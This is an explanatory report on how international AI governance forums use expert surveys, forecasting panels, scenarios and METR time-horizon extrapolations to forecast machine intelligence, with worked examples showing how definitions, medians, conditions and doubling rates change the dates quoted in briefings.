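# How expert forecasts of machine intelligence are used in international AI governance forums

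## The forums, and the kinds of forecast they use

Governments use summits, United Nations bodies and organisations such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to try to agree on how to handle artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Much of this work concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, so officials rely on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when.

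In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave governments four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD had developed. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems remain quick but unreliable at tasks that take people hours. In the second, progress slows, and they become useful assistants. In the third, rapid progress continues, and they carry out professional work that might take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The report describes all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probability for any of them.

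Such a wide range is unlikely to be wrong, but it is also hard to plan around. Bengio and colleagues concluded that governments need contingency plans for several futures at once. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (first published in 2025 and updated in June 2026), repeated the range and concluded that it called for "appropriate risk management practices", advice that would hold in any of the four futures. The page names no decision that depended on the forecast.

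### Who assesses and who negotiates

Some forums assess evidence and others bring governments together to discuss policy and agree texts. None of them can pass binding law.

The AI summits are meetings of ministers and heads of government, which company executives, researchers and civil society groups also attend. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed. Governments at a summit can sign a declaration, which commits them politically but not legally, and they can commission work, as they did at Bletchley with the *International AI Safety Report*.

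The UN and Barbados jointly hosted the Bridgetown summit of 23 November 2026. Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, wrote beforehand that the organisers did not aim to negotiate formal rules. *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, gave an expected attendance of about 150, including ministers, AI industry leaders and the heads of national AI safety institutes. The meeting ended with a call to action, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), led with a milder request that states begin discussions.

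The *International AI Safety Report* assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Its first full edition followed an interim version and appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's page *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback on drafts. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The writers decide which feedback to use, so governments cannot veto any of the text, but it does not commit them to anything either. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries, but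 not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

The UN has a newer scientific body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China have two each. The Assembly asked the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year synthesizing existing research, and excluded military AI from its remit. The members first met in March 2026 and issued a preliminary report that July, after about three months of work (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

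That report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel released its findings on 1 July (United Nations, 2026), and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so delegations had five days to read them. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and its formal result is a summary written by its two co-chairs. The second Dialogue has a little more weight, because the Assembly told its co-chairs to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. It meets in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

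The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures works less publicly. According to an undated OECD note, it meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. The co-chairs named in the note are Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German government foresight official. The group belongs to a network of experts that informally advises the OECD's working party on AI governance, where national delegates sit. Unlike the two scientific reports, the group's planned final report was to include policy recommendations.

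Some people serve on more than one of these bodies. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Russell is also a senior adviser to the report. Agreement between the bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no people in common.

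### Four kinds of forecast

Strictly defined, a forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity that includes a date, a probability or both. A scenario describes one possible future, usually without a probability, so it falls outside this definition. The forums nevertheless use scenarios for the same purpose as forecasts, so there are four kinds of material to distinguish.

In an expert survey, a large group of people chosen for their knowledge of the field answer the same questions. AI Impacts, for example, surveys published AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

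A forecasting panel is a group recruited to answer precisely worded questions through a structured procedure called an elicitation. Panels often include superforecasters, generalists picked for their accuracy on past questions rather than their knowledge of AI. In one Forecasting Research Institute study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. By July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was reporting a best score of 88% on the benchmark's first three tiers. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but the experts' forecast now looks low.

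Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend forward, assuming it continues in the same way. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of task they could complete had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, they wrote, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. An extrapolation does not estimate how likely the trend is to continue. The UN panel drew on the same line of research and wrote that agents would "soon" handle tasks of days or weeks if the recent rate of improvement continued, but it gave no year.

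The OECD uses scenarios to describe AI in 2030, and gives each one a historical parallel and a pathway of events that would have to lead to it. In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems act as expert collaborators that need people only for high-level direction. The parallel for stalled progress is passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

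The UN panel also listed "possible future trajectories" for the short, medium and long term. It placed self-improving agents in the long term but did not say how many years that covers. Nobody will be able to check such a forecast, and it is of little use to a ministry deciding on next year's budget.

### What a date needs before it means anything

Forecasters usually spread their belief about when a capability will arrive over many years, and this spread is a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the capability arrives by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, leaving 10% for later dates or never. The median is 2045, the year by which the capability is as likely as not to have arrived.

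"Median" can also describe a group's answers. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 2%, 5%, 8%, 30% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 8%, while the mean is 21% because the two high answers pull it up. A group median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it also hides them. The person who answered 60% may be the one worth talking to for a policymaker worried about rare disasters.

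A conditional forecast applies only if some other event occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%. An official who quotes the 18% without the assumption reports more than twice the superforecasters' unconditional estimate.

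Dates for "human-level AI" invite the same kind of accident, partly because the phrase has no agreed meaning. Three more exact terms are in use:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The OECD defines it as the point where AI might surpass human intelligence in a wide range of activities, which asks for more than a match but leaves the range vaguer.
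- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term in the AI Impacts surveys for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" takes in plumbing and nursing, and "more cheaply" adds an economic test.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains.

In the OECD's scenario of accelerating progress, AI systems in 2030 match or surpass people at cognitive work but still largely lag behind them at physical tasks. These systems would qualify as AGI in the usual sense, but not as HLMI. Two experts could therefore agree on every detail of that world and still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived by 2030 or was still some way off, because they used different definitions.

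Omitting the probability does as much damage. The invented forecaster above gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100. Without the percentages, the same forecast could appear as "human-level AI by 2030" in one briefing and "human-level AI by 2100" in another.

### The evidence dilemma

Both scientific bodies explain their work in terms of what they call an evidence dilemma. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same dilemma but emphasizes delay. Governments need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide.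 The panel says less about the harm a bad early rule could do, noting only that governments acting now do so with "insufficient scientific grounding". A reader who knew only the UN version would probably be more inclined to act.

The UN panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that government experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share. A shared international forecast may be the only one those countries get.

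Forecasts can help governments decide whether to act before harm occurs. Suppose a safeguard has a fixed cost and prevents a loss only if AI progress speeds up in the way the pilot study described. At the superforecasters' probability of 8%, the safeguard is worth buying if the loss it would prevent is more than 12.5 times its cost. At the experts' 20%, the loss has to be more than five times the cost. The worry about acting early is that the safeguard may not work. If it has only an even chance of working, both ratios double. Real decisions are more complicated, and some mistakes cannot be reversed, but the choice still depends on the probability, which the four OECD scenarios do not include.

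The dilemma also applies to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, and their review covers only evidence published before December 2025. The seven-month doubling time they gave governments in February 2026 was an average over about six years. By July, the UN panel was showing a doubling time of 4.6 months for the period since October 2024.

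## Choosing among expert surveys and forecasting panels

In late 2026, an official looking for a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive could quote 2042, 2050 or 2098. Each is a median from a recent survey of experts, and two come from the same survey. The dates differ because of how the survey teams worded the question, whom they asked and how they combined hundreds of answers into one year.

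### How the AI Impacts survey produces a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. That was about 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. In total, 2,778 people replied.

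To keep the survey short, the team showed most respondents only a random subset of the questions. It asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task.

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years and estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions produce different curves, though they should produce the same one. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability answers and 34 years away in the fixed-year answers. The published date of 2047 lies between the two.

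The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, with two numbers controlling its shape. Two numbers can match two points exactly but not always three, so the fitted curve can differ from the person's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that for one respondent, who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The overall result hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

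Finally, the team averaged the probabilities on the individual curves for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

Suppose three people answer at the start of 2025. Ada's median is 2030, Ben's is 2040 and Carla's is 2100. Assume each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, so the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 5 years for Ada, every 15 for Ben and every 75 for Carla. The probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's median wait.

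| By the start of | Ada | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 21% | 5% | 25% |
| 2035 | 75% | 37% | 9% | 40% |
| 2040 | 88% | 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 2060 | 99% | 80% | 28% | 69% |
| 2100 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040, which is the group's date. Averaging the three medians would have given 2057. If Carla changed her median from 2100 to 2500, the average of the medians would jump to 2190, while the group's date would move only to 2042. This is a good reason to average probabilities rather than years, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while years have no upper limit. When AI Impacts asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers.

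The 2040 result depends on more than Ben's forecast. If Carla kept her median of 2100 but gave HLMI no chance before 2050, the average would not reach 50% until 2043, even though nobody's median had changed. Each end of the averaged curve depends even more on a single forecaster. The curve reaches 10% in 2026, mostly because of Ada, and 90% only in about 2156, because of Carla.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability in each year instead of the mean, though he says he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. The choice matters most when respondents split into opposing groups. On the occupation question, one large group gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, and another gave probabilities near 100%. Under the original method, the first group's low probabilities keep the mean below 80% until 2843.

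### What the surveys have found since 2016

| Survey | Respondents analysed | 50% year, every task (HLMI) | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The occupation date moved later, then earlier. In 2023 the averaged curve also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which may matter more than the 2047 date to a government worried about being caught unprepared.

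The 2023 survey is better known for its answers about extinction. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Respondents also received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% for AI advances causing this at any time, 5% for AI advances causing it within 100 years, and 10% for an inability to control AI systems causing it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in their views. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which would explain the higher median.

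AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the main figures. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

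The survey's results came out 21 months after researchers answered it. If a minister hears in late 2026 that researchers "now expect" high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, that forecast was made before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

### What the gap between tasks and occupations shows

The HLMI question is about machines doing every task, and the other question is about machines doing every occupation. The forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. They should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The unprocessed answers from 2023 also show a gap. Among respondents who were given fixed years, the median chance of machines doing every task within 20 years was 30%, and the median for every occupation was 2%.

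Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupation question drew later dates than the HLMI question. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than those who have been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

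Whatever its cause, the 56-year gap between two ways of asking nearly the same question makes it hard to believe that researchers already have a settled date in mind. Many seem to work out an answer on the spot, and the wording influences it. A five-year change between two survey rounds is small compared with that gap. The trend is still informative, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical from round to round, but the forecast date is much less certain than a single year suggests.

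People who cite the survey usually leave out the occupation date. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He proposes merging the two questions with equal weight, which under his method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that a single headline number will circulate anyway, so it should at least draw on all the answers. He also notes that the published dates already merge the fixed-year and fixed-probability versions of each question. But a merged date of 2073 hides how much the answers to the two questions differ, so an international body would do better to print both dates if it has room.

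Definitions also change as one document reports another's results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about framing effects and cites the 69-year gap, but in the same passage it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts set a far higher bar, asking when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

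### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing group new questions every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI, and why. The panel also includes policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters.

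The Institute has a standing panel, so it can tell whether individuals have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. AI Impacts recruits respondents again for each round, so some of the change in its forecast dates could come from a change in who replied.

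The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecast for AGI, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

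The panelists forecast whether and when LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because their 50% chance by that year applies only if a condition they rate 80% likely is met. The same multiplication gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 if it rises evenly. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is also roughly 40%.

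These figures are approximate because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Take three invented panelists:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Eli | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Farah | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's own chance is 32%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panelists most confident that AGI will arrive also expected it soonest, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The Institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

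If a question asks what panelists will agree on, somebody can eventually check the answer by polling them, but the answer is easy to misreport as the probability of the event itself. An early LEAP report from the Forecasting Research Institute said experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the state of AI was closest to the rapid scenario. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

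### Comparing the dates

Briefings also often cite a date from Metaculus, an online platform where members of the public post and update forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that its median year fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. They do not give the wording of the question, and they caution that some of the forecasts they compare are about AGI while others are about "transformative" AI, which could reshape the economy without being general.

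| Forecast | Asked in | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 2024 | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms top professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050 if it happens before 2100; about 2057 without that condition |
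| Metaculus | 2025 | Not stated with the date | 2031 |

LEAP's experts gave a later date for their target than AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, although LEAP's target is easier to reach in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and lets the machine cost more than the person. LEAP's experts also answered sixteen months later, after a long run of surveys in which forecast dates had moved earlier. Both differences are reasons to expect a much earlier date from LEAP. The later date may be partly because AI Impacts asked what would be feasible, while LEAP requires a product on the market and a majority willing to call it AGI. The rest is probably due to who answered and to LEAP's definition, which is long enough to make people think about every office job in turn.

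Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on a Romanian technology site, reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Under that definition, 22.3% of respondents (23 people) said that AGI already exists. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

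### Whose expertise counts

In a pilot study cited in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two years, while superforecasters gave an 8% chance. A difference that large could change whether a government considers a safeguard worth its cost, so the choice of group matters.

Experts know the technology and have watched it develop, which is the case for relying on their forecasts. Grace and colleagues make this case for AI researchers, but they also concede that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly and that their own respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Superforecasters have a measured record, but only on questions whose answers are already known, and nobody has a record of forecasting whether six years of AI research can be done in two. Superforecasters will tend to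 start from how rarely such accelerations occur, which is usually sensible but could lead them to underestimate the chance of one.

In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

The LEAP results don't support treating superforecasters as the cautious group and correcting for it. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier year for AGI than experts did. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030, and model progress by May 2026 suggested that neither group was rash. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance by about twice as much as experts did.

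Employees of AI companies have higher expectations of AI than either the public or most academics. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at Anthropic, which published the study, and found that 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff at such a company can see models before release and use them heavily. They also chose to work there, often because they already expected rapid progress, and many have a financial stake in it. A secretariat should label their forecasts as evidence of what people close to the work expect.

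No weighting of these groups is neutral, so the pilot study's two medians should be reported separately. Their average, 14%, would represent neither group's view and hide the most useful finding, that people with different kinds of knowledge disagree by a factor of two and a half.

A Policy Delphi is better suited to questions that events will not settle, such as which AI rules are desirable. Experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, and the organisers record where they disagree instead of averaging their answers. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI governance in 2024. They invited 203 people and received answers from 29, including officials from the European Commission and Parliament. The participants considered some policies desirable but unlikely, including greater citizen participation, which a single forecast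 would have concealed. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second, so the results largely lack industry's views.

### Who did not answer

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have raised several objections to the sample, and Grace has replied to most of them. Her replies are fairly strong on extinction risk but weaker on forecast dates.

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If the people who didn't respond think differently from those who did, the results are biased. In AI Impacts' reply, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. She adds that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the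 later extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

That calculation covers only people who started the survey, so it cannot rule out a difference between them and the 85% who never did. A response rate that is typical for this kind of survey can still produce a skewed sample. The vague invitation is a better reason to trust the sample, since most people could not have known they would be asked about extinction when they decided whether to take part.

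People who worry about AI safety may also be keener to respond. Grace thinks this is probably true but that there are too few of them to matter. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole group. This is the most convincing of her replies, although it isn't direct evidence about HLMI dates.

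Selection could bias a survey's forecast in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. But the researchers who ran the 2024 survey think their sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues, according to Portfolio. If company researchers resemble Anthropic's staff, including more of them would give an earlier date.

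The team looked up details about non-respondents in 2023 and found that people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Grace argues that correcting for this would make the results more alarming. She is right about the people on the mailing list, but for a UN body the larger problem is the list itself. It includes only authors at six prestigious venues, so countries with few such authors have almost no influence on the result, however many of them reply.

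Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2023 survey, and some critics suspect that the team wanted to please these funders. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents, to reduce bias. Delegations may still ask about the funding, so the funders' names belong in the briefing.

### Checks before quoting a date

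Grace herself says the forecasts are rough estimates, and that they are often a better reason to study a problem more closely than to act on the exact numbers. A secretariat that still wants to quote a forecast should make these checks.

- Find the exact question in the original survey and copy the definition from there. Even the Institute's own article on the LEAP results has a footnote that defines AGI as beating top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which differs from the definition panelists saw.
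- Look for a second question on the same subject. If it produced a very different date, quote both.
- Give the date on which people answered as well as the date of publication.
- Check whether the forecast depends on a condition, and whether it concerns an event or what a panel will say about the event.
- Report how many people answered that particular question, how many the organisers invited, and where the list came from.
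- Give at least two points on the curve. Adamczewski suggests a sentence such as "unlikely (20%) by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103" for his merged results.
- Describe how widely individuals disagreed. The published graphs show a narrow 95% confidence band, but this only measures how precisely the team knows the average. For 2048, on Adamczewski's merged data, a quarter of respondents were below 1% and a quarter were above 60%.

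A briefing note could describe the latest AI Impacts survey this way: "In December 2024, researchers who had published at six leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2098. About one in ten of those invited replied."

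## Extrapolating measured trends and checking how forecasts fared

Besides surveying experts, a government can measure what AI systems can already do and project the trend forward. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel both did this using measurements from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human.

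### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 software and research tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer program marks every answer.

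Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times.

AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer. For each system, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

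chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Bengio and colleagues give the best systems of 2025 a 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. On a curve through both points, *β* is about 0.86 and the same system has a 20% chance of finishing a 12.5-hour task.

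METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it tracks new systems, explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, regardless of how long the AI takes. It is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work alone. The people METR timed also knew less about each task than someone who does it as part of their job. When Kwa and colleagues timed contractors fixing problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be between 3 and 12 minutes if based on the maintainers' times. In a briefing, the claim that AI can do "a month of work" therefore refers to a month of work for a capable newcomer.

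### From a horizon to a forecast

Extrapolation takes one line of arithmetic:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

If the time horizon at 80% success starts at 30 minutes and doubles every seven months, it would double 6.9 times in 48 months and reach about 58 hours, or seven working days. If it doubles every four months, it would double 12 times over the same period and reach about 2,050 hours, roughly a working year.

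Official texts have used doubling times across this range. Bengio and colleagues used seven months, based on Kwa and colleagues' estimate of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote "four to seven months". In January 2026, shortly before the *International AI Safety Report* came out, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, with doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

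| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon after 48 months | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Bengio and colleagues, average over about six years | 58 hours | 7 days |
| 6.6 months | UN panel's chart, before October 2024 | 77 hours | 10 days |
| 4.6 months | UN panel's chart, since October 2024 | 690 hours | 4 months |
| 4 months | Low end of the UN panel's range | 2,050 hours | 1 year |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 43,700 hours | 22 years |

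The table applies every rate to an 80% horizon, although METR's headline rates are for 50% horizons. This makes little difference because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for both.

An error in the growth rate affects a forecast more than an error in the starting point. If METR's horizons were ten times too long, every projected date would be 3.3 doublings later, which is 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 13 if they double every four. The effect of a wrong rate keeps growing, so the four-month and seven-month projections differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 35 after four.

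The rate also determines how much time governments think they have. Suppose officials want rules in place before AI can do a month of skilled software work, which METR counts as 167 hours, with 80% success. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the length of task AI can do would reach that level in late 2030 if it doubles every seven months, or in autumn 2028 if it doubles every four. A government expecting the later date can wait for several more annual reports and then legislate in the usual way, while one expecting the earlier date would probably have to begin drafting now or rely on powers it already has.

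### Which rate the evidence supports

The seven-month average was defensible because it drew on the longest series of data. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend since 2024, which rested on only seven leading models. They estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They also reported the faster trend, which gave an even chance of reaching that horizon by 2027. The 80% interval did not account for possible changes in the trend, which they considered one of the two main sources of uncertainty, along with whether results on their tasks carry over to real work.

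In the UN panel's chart, horizons doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. The panel's range of "four to seven months" includes both rates but reads like uncertainty about a single one. A delegate might reasonably settle on the midpoint of 5.5 months, which describes neither period. It would have been clearer to write that the doubling time had fallen from nearly seven months to under five.

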